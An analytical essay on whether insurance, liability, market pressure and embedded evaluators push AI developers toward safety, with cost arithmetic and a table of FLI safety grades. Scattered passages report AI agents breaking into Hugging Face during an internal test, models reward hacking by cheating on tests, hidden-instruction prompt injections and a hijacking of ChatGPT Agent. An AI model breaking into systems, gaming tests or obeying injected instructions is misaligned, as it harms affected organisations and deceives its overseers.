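Terrorism insurance needed more help from the government. After insurers paid more than $30 billion for the attacks of September 11, 2001, many began to exclude terrorism. Under a law passed in 2002 and renewed several times, American insurers have to offer commercial customers terrorism cover. After a large attack, the government pays 80% of each insurer's losses above a deductible equal to 20% of its annual premiums, up to a total of $100 billion a year for the programme. The law made cover available again, but the government charges nothing in advance for its share and so doesn't reward precautions. A building's owner can't do much about terrorism, whereas an AI developer has much more control over how dangerous its models are, so a free guarantee would do more to weaken the developer's incentive to take precautions.

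Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors instead of insurers. Investors put up, say, $200 million and receive interest well above the ordinary rate. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the money, and the company or government that issued the bond uses it to pay for the damage. The extra interest is a market price for the risk, set by people who will lose money if they have underestimated it. Most of these bonds cover hurricanes and earthquakes, but insurers have issued some for large cyberattacks since 2023.

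Bonds for AI disasters could show outsiders which developers investors considered most dangerous. But each bond would need a clear rule for when investors lose their money, and that rule would be hard to write for an event whose cause people might dispute for years. The World Bank's pandemic bonds paid about $196 million in 2020, and critics complained that the bonds' payout conditions had delayed the money for months. The whole market for catastrophe bonds was worth a little over $50 billion in 2025, about 0.5% of the harm in the example. A judgment-proof developer would also have no more reason to issue such a bond than to buy full insurance.

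### Making developers buy catastrophe insurance

Developers are unlikely to volunteer to pay for harm when they could leave the cost to their victims, so the main proposals depend on legislatures or courts. Trout wants a law that makes developers buy insurance with high limits, but only for the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. He also wants to encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. He would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they cover, because a developer using one would be insuring itself.

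Each part of this design addresses a weakness of ordinary insurance. If there were only one insurer, a developer couldn't switch to a cheaper rival after the insurer had made it safer. The members of a mutual share one another's losses, so they have a reason to support inspections.

Compulsory insurance has worked for smaller companies. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of Texas, which required oil and gas producers to guarantee that they could pay for environmental damage. Small producers caused less damage afterwards, partly because some of them left the industry. Insurers could easily cover the harm those producers might do, but no insurer can cover the $8 trillion in damage that the developer in the example couldn't pay for.

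Trout accepts that insurers could do little about this for the largest companies. When he wrote, Anthropic was valued at about $60 billion, and he thought a sudden $20 billion liability might bankrupt such a startup. By October 2026 Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. It could therefore probably pay for any accident that insurers could cover, and insurance would barely raise the cost to the company of accidents it couldn't pay for.

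The better argument for a mutual is that it lets developers share the cost of safety. Suppose the $3 billion practice is research that would halve the risk at five similar developers. Each developer would save $1 billion a year, so none would fund the research alone. If they split the cost, each would pay $600 million, which is less than it would save. A mutual could collect the money and make sure nobody benefited without paying. This wouldn't work for a practice that each developer has to pay for separately, such as delaying its own model.

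Compulsory insurance could create moral hazard for smaller accidents that a developer could afford to cover without insurance. Shavell found that compulsory full insurance leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe how careful a company is, but to no care if they can't. A mutual's inspectors might observe a lot if the developers who own the mutual don't limit what they can see.

Lawmakers could instead require companies to hold enough assets to pay for the harm. But Shavell warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that this can keep out companies that ought to be allowed to operate. No developer has $10 trillion, and a lower requirement would exclude small developers while leaving the largest ones unable to pay for a catastrophe in full.

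### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed using small accidents to make developers pay for risking large ones. Nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or kills everyone. But if similar carelessness first causes a minor accident, a court could order the developer to pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, based on the much greater harm it had risked.

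In the example, the developer ignores $8 trillion of the possible harm, which at a 0.1% annual risk is an expected $8 billion a year. Suppose it also has a 5% chance each year of a near miss with the same underlying cause. Punitive damages of $160 billion per near miss would then cost it an average of $8 billion a year. If the $3 billion practice also halved the chance of near misses, it would save the developer $4 billion in expected punitive damages and $1 billion in expected losses from a catastrophe, so the developer would adopt it.

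This is an elegant solution, because a company worth $2 trillion could pay $160 billion. It works less well if catastrophes come with little warning. If near misses had only a 0.2% chance each year, the damages would have to be $4 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. A developer might also learn to prevent the minor accidents without making a catastrophe less likely.

American courts would probably resist awards this large. If a near miss did $50 million of damage, a $160 billion punitive award would be 3,200 times the compensation. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said few punitive awards above single-digit multiples of compensation would be constitutional, although it has sometimes considered the harm that could have happened as well as the harm that did. Most states also reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless behaviour, so Weil's proposal would need new legislation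 or a large change in how judges apply existing law.

It would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. Anthropic searched its own records for break-ins in July 2026, but a company that expected a $160 billion bill might decide not to.

### Paying the government for the risk

Some industry officials have asked the US government to provide a liability backstop, according to the Hindustan Times. If the government simply promised to pay whatever developers and insurers couldn't, victims would be better off, but developers would have no new reason to be careful. Developers would have less reason than they do now if the promise also protected their shareholders. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* reports that some people in government and the industry oppose shielding developers from liability because they think the risk of being held liable makes companies manage their risks.

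Trout suggests that the government could act as the insurer of last resort and charge developers premiums based on their risk. In the example, it would charge $8 billion a year to cover the $8 trillion that the developer couldn't pay. The safety practice would halve this premium, saving the developer $4 billion a year on top of the $1 billion it already saves, so the developer would adopt the practice. This could work even for the risk of extinction, since the developer pays in advance. Trout acknowledges that the premium for extinction would be a tax on dangerous activity, and he would spend the money on safety and other public programmes.

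The risk is hard to estimate. If officials thought the annual chance was 0.01%, they would set the tax at $800 million, and the developer would still decline the practice. If they thought it was 1%, the tax would be $80 billion, about as much as Anthropic's annual sales at October's rate. Experts easily disagree by a factor of 100, and the developers being taxed would have the best information about the risk and an obvious reason to understate it.

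Governments could avoid putting a price on the risk by requiring safety practices directly. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues for licensing and independent testing because damages, bonds and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterward. Shavell also lists safety regulation among the remedies for judgment-proof companies, but notes that regulators have to know which precautions to require. When Mondaq reviewed the competing AI bills in Congress in autumn 2026, they were unlikely to advance soon. According to PJ Media, company executives already wanted to shape the policies that American leaders would turn to after a first catastrophe.

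## Which developers can ignore these pressures?

A developer that isn't judgment-proof may still escape market pressure if it finds enough customers, recruits and investors who don't care about a particular safety practice. Economists call this market segmentation, meaning that different sellers serve groups of buyers who want different things. The developer can lose cautious people to more careful companies and keep doing business with everyone else.

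### How large must the cautious group be?

Let M be the profit a developer would make each year if it won all the business open to it. Let s be the share of that business that requires a certain safety practice, and C the yearly cost of the practice. Without the practice, the developer earns (1 − s) × M. With it, the developer earns M − C. So it has a financial reason to adopt the practice only if

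s × M > C

If a developer has M = $4 billion and C = $500 million (both invented figures), adopting the practice is profitable only when the cautious share exceeds 12.5%. If 10% of the business requires the practice, adopting it brings in $400 million and costs $500 million, so the developer does better without it. At 20%, adopting it brings in $800 million, so the developer should adopt it.

The threshold is often higher. Careful rivals may already serve the cautious buyers, and if the laggard could win only a quarter of them, cautious buyers would have to make up more than half of the market. The practice may also drive other customers away. If customers who would leave over stricter refusals account for 10% of the business, the laggard loses another $400 million by adopting the practice, and cautious buyers have to make up more than 22.5% of the market.

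A developer can sometimes avoid the choice by selling a strict version of its model to banks and a looser one to the public. This works for refusals, which the developer can set separately for each product, but not for protecting the model against theft or delaying its release.

Growth lowers the threshold for some practices. If M doubles and a testing team still costs $500 million, a cautious share of 6.25% is enough. But a three-month delay costs more as sales grow, so a larger company may not find it easier to wait.

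### What shields a laggard

Some customers want what a safety practice would remove. Grok is the chatbot of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which his rocket company SpaceX bought in February 2026. PC Gamer's *SpaceX has listed Grok's 'spicy' mode as a risk* quotes the filing for SpaceX's share sale, which describes a "Spicy" image mode and an "Unhinged" voice mode, both designed to be less reserved. People who choose these modes would find a stricter Grok worse. Other customers mainly want a low price, so a cheap model from a laggard suits them well.

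Founders with voting control don't have to listen to cautious investors. Moneywise put Musk's share of SpaceX's votes after its listing at about 79%. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), each share in one class carries ten votes, and that class elects a majority of the board. Pension fund leaders asked for at least basic protections for shareholders, according to IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?*, but other investors bought the shares. SpaceX sold them at $135 in June, and they closed at $147.79 on October 20. Founder control can also protect a careful developer, as Anthropic's founders intend theirs to.

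Income from another business also makes pressure from investors easier to ignore. Meta can pay for its models with advertising revenue, so it doesn't need to persuade a cautious investor to fund the next one.

A developer can lose the pressure from its own staff if everyone who would object leaves. Suppose 100 of a laggard's 1,000 researchers care enough about safety to leave, and replacing each one costs $2 million. The developer pays $200 million once, compared with $500 million every year for the practice. If the replacements don't share the worry, it doesn't face the same threat of departures the following year. Meanwhile, the 100 who left have probably joined a more careful company, where their influence is less needed. Figures on staff movements can't show how far this has happened, because people change employers for many other reasons.

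A rich company can also manage without an insurer. Moneywise reports that SpaceX estimated its potential liability in pending matters, some of them about Grok, at roughly $530 million. SpaceX made a profit of $4.4 billion in the third quarter, so about 11 days' profit would cover that sum.

Even a developer with cautious customers can escape their influence by using a model only inside the company. Customers don't sign contracts for such a model or send questionnaires about it, and they may not know it exists. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test at OpenAI. The developer can still profit from an internal model if it speeds up research, so investors have a reason to welcome it. Employees are then the main people who can both see a problem and object to it.

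A good safety reputation may also protect a developer from criticism. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, claims in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that Anthropic enjoys a "halo effect" among people who work on AI safety. It says some of them avoid criticising Anthropic because they fear losing funding or career opportunities. The Center isn't a neutral observer, because it led the public statement against Anthropic before the company's listing. That statement, however, now has more than 1,000 signatories who were willing to criticise the company.

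### Do the safest developers sell the most?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is probably the broadest comparison of developers' safety practices. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies in six areas, including testing, safety frameworks and protection for whistleblowers, and averaged their grades. The table shows these grades and each developer's main sources of money.

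| Developer | Grade, December 2025 | Grade and score, July 2026 | Main sources of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Investors and model sales, about $17 billion in July to September |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | Investors and model sales, about $10 billion in July to September |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | Alphabet's advertising and cloud businesses |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | Advertising |
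| Z.ai | D | D- (0.88) | Investors and model sales |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- (0.87) | Online retail and cloud computing |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | SpaceX, whose AI unit took in $7.6 billion in July to September |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | Its founder's hedge fund, at least at first |
| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Investors and model sales |

The two developers with the highest grades also sell a great deal of AI. Their sales may explain their safety practices more than the reverse, because a company with billions in revenue can more easily afford the testers and long reports that earn a good grade. Customers may be rewarding safety, but both developers also make some of the most capable models, which could explain the sales.

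Changes over time are a little more informative. xAI fell from fourth in the previous edition (Fortune, 2025) to seventh by July. In the third quarter, SpaceX's AI revenue was more than nine times its level a year earlier. Most of this came from renting out computing power, according to KSL's *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges*, so it is weak evidence about Grok's customers. But The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump* also mentions increased adoption of Grok, so Grok grew despite the poor grade.

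The index has serious limits. The experts rely mostly on what companies publish, so they can't easily tell a careless developer from a secretive one. They can't check companies' claims or assess how well a developer protects its models from theft. The evidence stops on June 3, before the summer's break-ins. The experts also choose how much weight to give each item within an area, so a gap as small as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba means nothing.

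The grade also depends partly on cooperation with the institute, including whether a company answered its survey and whether it endorsed a statement against building superintelligence that the institute organised in October 2025. xAI left the survey unanswered for the first time since the first edition, so some of the fall in its grade may be due to that rather than to worse practices.

Tests of the models give a slightly different ranking. In December, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results on reward hacking, in which a model finds a loophole that earns a good score without doing the task. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI and Anthropic models took the top seven places. Google's grade on the index is far higher than xAI's, but its Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated 62.8% of the time, compared with 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.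 The index mostly measures how a company behaves, which is at best a rough guide to how any one of its models will behave.

### xAI after two scandals

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI released Grok 4 the next day but did not publish a report on its safety tests until August. Within a week of the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI about as large as Anthropic's.

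Wired reported that the General Services Administration dropped xAI from a planned group of government suppliers after the posts, and later reported that the White House wanted Grok back on the list. In September the agency agreed to offer Grok to federal departments for 42 cents each. The political influence of xAI's owner may have mattered more here than market pressure.

The second scandal began around the new year. dev.ua reports that Grok generated sexualised images of women and minors without their consent, which led to investigations and a series of lawsuits. In the same month, xAI announced it had raised $20 billion, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would run on the Pentagon's networks.

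SpaceX merged with xAI in February in a deal worth $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *SpaceX revenue jumps 161% to $14.58 billion* (2026). Musk controlled both companies, so the merger doesn't show that independent investors had forgiven the scandal. The $20 billion investment is better evidence of that, though the investors had presumably agreed to most of it before they knew how serious the problem was.

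Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok over the images, and xAI restricted its image tools within weeks. SpaceX later warned investors about "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past", according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). A ban greatly changes the condition, because all of the developer's business in that country then depends on the practice, including business from people who never cared about it.

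That pressure was about a visible harm. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, and no procedure connecting the danger thresholds in its framework to decisions about model releases. Few users would notice these gaps, and no government blocked Grok over them.

### Meta improved anyway

Meta has most of the same protection. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, and advertisers who want to reach Facebook's users have little reason to ask how Meta tests its models. Yet the company rose from sixth place to fourth. It published a fuller account of how it identifies risks, and its bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults, now cover some catastrophic risks.

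So a developer that could ignore the market doesn't always ignore safety. But the market may not deserve the credit. The institute notes that five developers, including Meta and xAI, published or updated their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. It also criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement that stops a critic from disparaging the company, which could discourage employees from reporting a problem. (The next section examines how frameworks spread.)

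### Models that nobody has to buy

Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral all publish open-weight models, which people can download and run on their own machines. A hospital that runs a DeepSeek model on its own computers pays DeepSeek nothing, and DeepSeek may not know about it. If the hospital stops using the model because DeepSeek lacks a safety practice, DeepSeek loses no revenue. For downloads, M is zero, so s × M is zero even if every user is cautious.

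The developers still face some pressure, because they earn money in other ways, such as running the models for customers, and popularity helps them sell those services and recruit staff. But the people who contribute most to a model's popularity may be programmers who like it because it is cheap and easy to modify.

Testing before release is also more important for open models, because it is the last chance to find a dangerous ability. After release, anyone with the files can train the model further until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can't withdraw copies already downloaded. None of these four developers had published a full safety framework by the time of the index. The institute thought the grades of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own initiative.

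Mistral replied that the index doesn't suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. This is partly fair, since a company can't monitor how people use a model on their own computers. But it can still test the model for dangerous abilities before publishing it.

Companies that build products on open models could create some demand for safety, because they answer to their own customers. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that a business hosting an open model wants to know that it behaves reasonably by default, and he hopes that published results will start a "race to the top". Attackers who hid malicious instructions in a document or web page succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, compared with 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. A business has a selfish reason to avoid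 the Nvidia model, but much less reason to ask whether either model could help someone make a weapon.

### How Anthropic's sales can fund a rival

A laggard can also profit from a leader's success. Anthropic needs more computing power than it owns, and SpaceX has built some of the world's largest data centres. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI subsidiary up to $120.5 billion for computing power under agreements that run into 2029. According to Anthropic's filing, quoted in Hindustan Times, the payments will be about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, which Anthropic expected to happen in December 2026.

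The agreement has grown quickly. In May it was worth nearly $45 billion, with payments of $1.25 billion a month (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). At the new rate, the monthly payments would be more than half of what Anthropic took in per month during the third quarter.

An unnamed customer already provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in that quarter, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg, citing a person familiar with the matter, reported that the customer was Anthropic, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. SpaceX spent $16.4 billion on data centres and other long-term AI investments in the same quarter. At the full rate, Anthropic would pay $9.3 billion a quarter, equal to 57% of that spending.

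SpaceX has to spend some of Anthropic's payments on power, chips and staff, and it can't train Grok on the machines that Anthropic is using. But SpaceX told investors that it had enough capacity for its own models as well. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that it is training Grok 5 at Colossus II, one of the two sites where Anthropic rents computing power. A business that chooses Claude because Anthropic is careful may therefore help to pay for a competitor graded F.

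The $120.5 billion is the most Anthropic would pay SpaceX. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* says that the periods in which neither side can cancel end in January and March 2027, after which either can leave on 90 days' notice. In mid-November, Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) reported unchanged terms and no notice of cancellation.

In principle, this makes Anthropic an unusually powerful customer. It could threaten to leave unless xAI adopted a safety practice, and $37 billion a year is far more than most practices would cost. But published accounts of the agreements mention no such condition. The threat would also work only if Anthropic could find the computing power elsewhere, and Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back.

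### When does a laggard become exposed?

A laggard is less able to ignore these pressures when it wants customers who ask more questions. In August SpaceX bought Cursor, a popular AI programming tool. Many companies let such tools read and change their software, so they have reason to ask who can see their code and how often the tool makes dangerous mistakes. If SpaceX wants to sell Grok to the same customers, cautious buyers should make up a larger share of its potential business. It could still satisfy most of them with better data protection and a stricter version of Grok for businesses, without changing how it tests for catastrophic risks.

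Selling shares to the public also forces a company to disclose its risks. SpaceX had to tell investors about the inquiries into Grok's images and the possible loss of markets, and lawyers, journalists and rivals' salespeople can use that information. But the people who bought shares couldn't outvote Musk, so the listing made xAI's problems more visible without giving outsiders much power to fix them.

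A lawsuit can force a developer to change even if its customers and shareholders are content. The advocacy groups that are suing Anthropic over catastrophic risks are also suing SpaceX, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and want the court to stop conduct that they consider illegal. If they won, SpaceX would have to change. However, the case treats the leaders and SpaceX much the same, so it gives none of them a particular reason to be the most careful. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Mistral aren't named in it.

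## Have safety practices spread from one developer to another because of the market?

Since 2023, frontier developers have adopted many of the same safety practices, and Anthropic or OpenAI usually went first. A race to the top would produce this pattern, but other causes could too. Governments asked for some of these practices at summits and later required them by law. The same accident sometimes alarmed several developers at once. And some practices are so easy to adopt that a company might copy them under little pressure.

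Timing can help separate these explanations. If a government caused a change, we would expect developers to adopt the practice shortly before a summit or a legal deadline. If an accident caused it, we would expect the change in the following weeks, and if the market did, after developers lost recruits or contracts. Companies' stated reasons are also some evidence, though companies have an obvious motive to describe pressure as principle. The best evidence of market pressure would be a developer that adopted an expensive practice where no law applied and kept it when rivals didn't.

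| Practice | Date | Who adopted it | What else was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | September 2023 | Anthropic | Britain was preparing the first international AI safety summit |
| | December 2023 | OpenAI (draft) | The summit had taken place the month before |
| | May 2024 | Google DeepMind | The Seoul summit was days away |
| | February 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (draft) | The deadline agreed at Seoul had arrived |
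| System card or similar report | March 2023 | OpenAI, for GPT-4 | No law applied |
| | July 2023 | Anthropic, Meta | The White House was collecting voluntary commitments |
| | December 2023 | Google, for Gemini | Google had made those commitments |
| | August 2025 | xAI, for Grok 4 | EU duties began that month |
| Outside testing before release | By March 2023 | OpenAI, Anthropic | No law applied |
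| | August 2024 | OpenAI, Anthropic (agreements with a US government institute) | Both had promised outside testing |
| Embedded evaluators | October 2026 | Anthropic | Models had broken into other organisations that summer |
| | November 2026 | OpenAI | It had signed a White House accord, and California was suing it |

### Frameworks and summits

OpenAI published a safety framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind published one eight months after Anthropic. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI published theirs that February. Losing recruits or contracts is unlikely to have made four companies act in the same month, so the summit explains their timing much better than the market does.

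But the governments had no way to enforce the promise. Mistral and Zhipu, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, had also signed at Seoul, and neither had published a full framework by the summer of 2026.

The market may have had more influence on OpenAI, which had no deadline in December 2023 and competed with Anthropic for researchers. OpenAI also risked little, because a few employees can write a framework in months and the early ones left companies plenty of freedom. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compared the early frameworks to a minimum viable product, the rough first version that a software company releases and then improves. He described many of the commitments as vague and thinly justified, and thought critics should focus more on how often companies revised them.

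Customers wanted copyright indemnities, and these spread to nearly every large supplier much faster than safety frameworks did. There is no similar evidence that customers asked Meta for a safety framework.

New frameworks will be weaker evidence of market pressure because the law now requires many of them. The EU's duties began in August 2025. Since January 2026, California has required the largest frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and issue a report with each new model. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. A bill introduced in Illinois in 2025 also called for yearly outside audits.

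### Model reports and outside tests

A system card is a report on a model's abilities, faults and safety tests that a developer publishes alongside the model. Customers can use it to decide whether the model suits their work, but developers don't seem to suffer much when they leave it out. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. The next month OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying that it wasn't a frontier model. Neither company appears to have lost significant business as a result.

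There are more signs that reputation mattered with outside testing. In 2024 Sam Altman said OpenAI would give the US AI Safety Institute early access to its next model. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, he also reaffirmed the company's promise to spend at least 20% of its computing power on safety, a promise Jan Leike had accused it of breaking. The offer of early access looks at least partly like a response to public criticism.

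Testing can also protect customers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent. The testers combined them with a trick that hijacked the agent, and could then take over its computer session about half the time. A customer would want OpenAI to fix that, and OpenAI listed greater adoption of AI among the benefits of such work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that outside assessments catch blind spots and build trust.

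The market is less likely to explain why Meta joined a test of dangers to outsiders. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which gave METR access to their most capable internal models. California law doesn't require such a test, and Meta's advertisers had little reason to ask for one. Taking part probably required little of each company, though it could have produced an embarrassing result.

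### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do this too.

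This may be the clearest case so far of a race to the top, since no law required the promise and OpenAI copied it almost at once. The promise was also riskier than publishing a framework, because it offered more access to people who had publicly criticised Anthropic's work. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the section on automated AI research in an Anthropic risk report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR's objections included the sample size and wording of a staff survey.

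But shared alarm would explain the timing just as well. The promises came two months after the Hugging Face break-in and four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation. Alberto adds that some people saw Amodei's essay as marketing for Anthropic's share sale. The companies had also been moving in this direction. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, had prompted Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to discuss a joint body to test models.

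On September 18, more than 100 researchers and others signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signers wanted evaluators to control what they published and to have no other significant business with the company they were assessing. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, didn't meet the second condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic and that Anthropic would pay it directly.

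Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on October 15, was much stronger. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools broadly similar to what Anthropic's risk assessors have. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. It can remove information in a few agreed categories, such as customer data, but METR may say publicly whether it thinks the removals were justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) notes that METR is so far the only evaluator with employee-level access. Evaluators in the middle of Anthropic's three tiers can also publish without its approval, but those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need it.

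OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16, with METR and three other research organisations.

| Evaluator | What it examines at OpenAI | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Can interview pre-approved staff, but needs OpenAI to confirm what they say or must establish it independently before publishing |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers one run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
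| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks and can't publish results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

Some of these projects could be very useful. Apollo is sending six people for four months, and OpenAI can't remove a finding from its reports just because it is unfavourable. But Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, argues that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise, partly because none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of them can read the staff's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI replied that no standards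 for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

Short visits can miss a lot. The outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face break-in spent only six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents they considered less reliable than human researchers. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.)

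OpenAI's reasons for copying the promise should become clearer over the next few months. If it worries about losing recruits and customers to Anthropic, it has a reason to give the evaluators more access. If it was mainly responding to the summer's alarm, it may keep their access limited once people stop talking about Hugging Face. A decision by Meta or xAI to embed evaluators without a law requiring it would also be informative, but neither appears to have done so.

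### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers have also copied a way to weaken their commitments. In October 2024 Anthropic added a note to its framework saying that it might lower its safeguards if a rival reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its own measures might depend on whether the rest of the industry adopted them. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. It promised to announce any such change publicly, and to make the change only if doing so didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

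The clauses make most sense for misuse. A terrorist needs only one model that will help, so once a rival offers an equally capable model without safeguards, Anthropic's refusals prevent much less harm. The clauses make less sense when the danger is a developer losing control of its own model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of five developers has a 1% annual chance of causing a catastrophe without good safeguards and a 0.5% chance with them. If all five have safeguards, the total risk is about 2.5%. If one developer drops them, the risk rises to about 3%. If the other four then drop theirs too, it rises to about 5%.

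Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its policy's promise to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. In late 2024 it was still promising to delay a dangerous model until it could put fixes in place, according to Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios*. Semafor reported that under the new policy Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports, including the one METR criticised in May.

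Anthropic explained that it made little sense to promise this alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes this explanation in a proposal for industry self-regulation. The policy also argued that if careful developers stopped, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

This argument is reasonable, but it is also evidence against a race to the top. Anthropic had kept its promise to pause in place for 29 months, and its rivals had not matched it closely enough for Anthropic to feel safe keeping it. They had copied the framework, which was easy to adopt, more readily than the commitment to pause, which might have made them fall behind.

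Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the quarter after the retreat, so customers didn't obviously punish it. But the Pentagon dispute peaked the same week as the retreat and won the company a lot of public sympathy, which could have hidden any damage. Anthropic and OpenAI also voluntarily paused some work that summer, so a developer without a firm promise may still stop if it is worried enough.

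### Adler's argument and a reply

In *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (April 2025), Steven Adler agrees that competition can improve safety. When customers complain that a model is unreliable or untrustworthy, its developer hurries to fix it, and a rival whose model has the same fault has to hurry too. But he thinks competition can't solve what he calls the adoption problem, getting every relevant developer to use practices that are safe enough. His main example is Meta, which published a framework 17 months after Anthropic did. He therefore wants minimum safety practices to "lift up the floor".

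Arithmetic supports him. If each of nine developers independently had a 90% chance of adopting a practice, there would be only a 39% chance that all nine adopted it, and for some dangers, one developer without the practice is enough to cause harm.

Amodei's best counterevidence is his account of rivals taking an interest in the practices that had attracted recruits to Anthropic. In a passage that Zvi quotes, he adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. This only partly answers Adler, whose complaint is about adoption, because rivals can take an interest in a practice without adopting it.

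A stronger reply is that voluntary practices give lawmakers something to copy. Anthropic and others showed that a company could write a safety framework and keep selling models. California then required the largest developers to have one, including those that had been slow to adopt one voluntarily. On this view, the race to the top needn't reach every developer, because it makes a law easier to write and makes it harder to argue that companies can't comply. Karnofsky similarly hoped that policymakers would encourage companies to keep improving their early frameworks.

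Adler could accept all of this, since he wants both competition and minimum standards. The main weakness of the reply is the delay, because California's law took effect more than two years after Anthropic's framework. A law that copies existing policies may also copy their gaps. By September 2026, Amodei himself was asking for more than a race to the top. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom and called for developers to slow their progress. Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), agreed about the incentives but objected to letting the industry regulate itself, noting that Amodei's company was winning the race.

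### Responsible Care

The chemical industry tried a voluntary code decades earlier. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. America's main chemical trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, a set of codes on pollution, accidents and other risks. Every member had to accept the codes, but in the early years the association didn't punish companies that ignored them.

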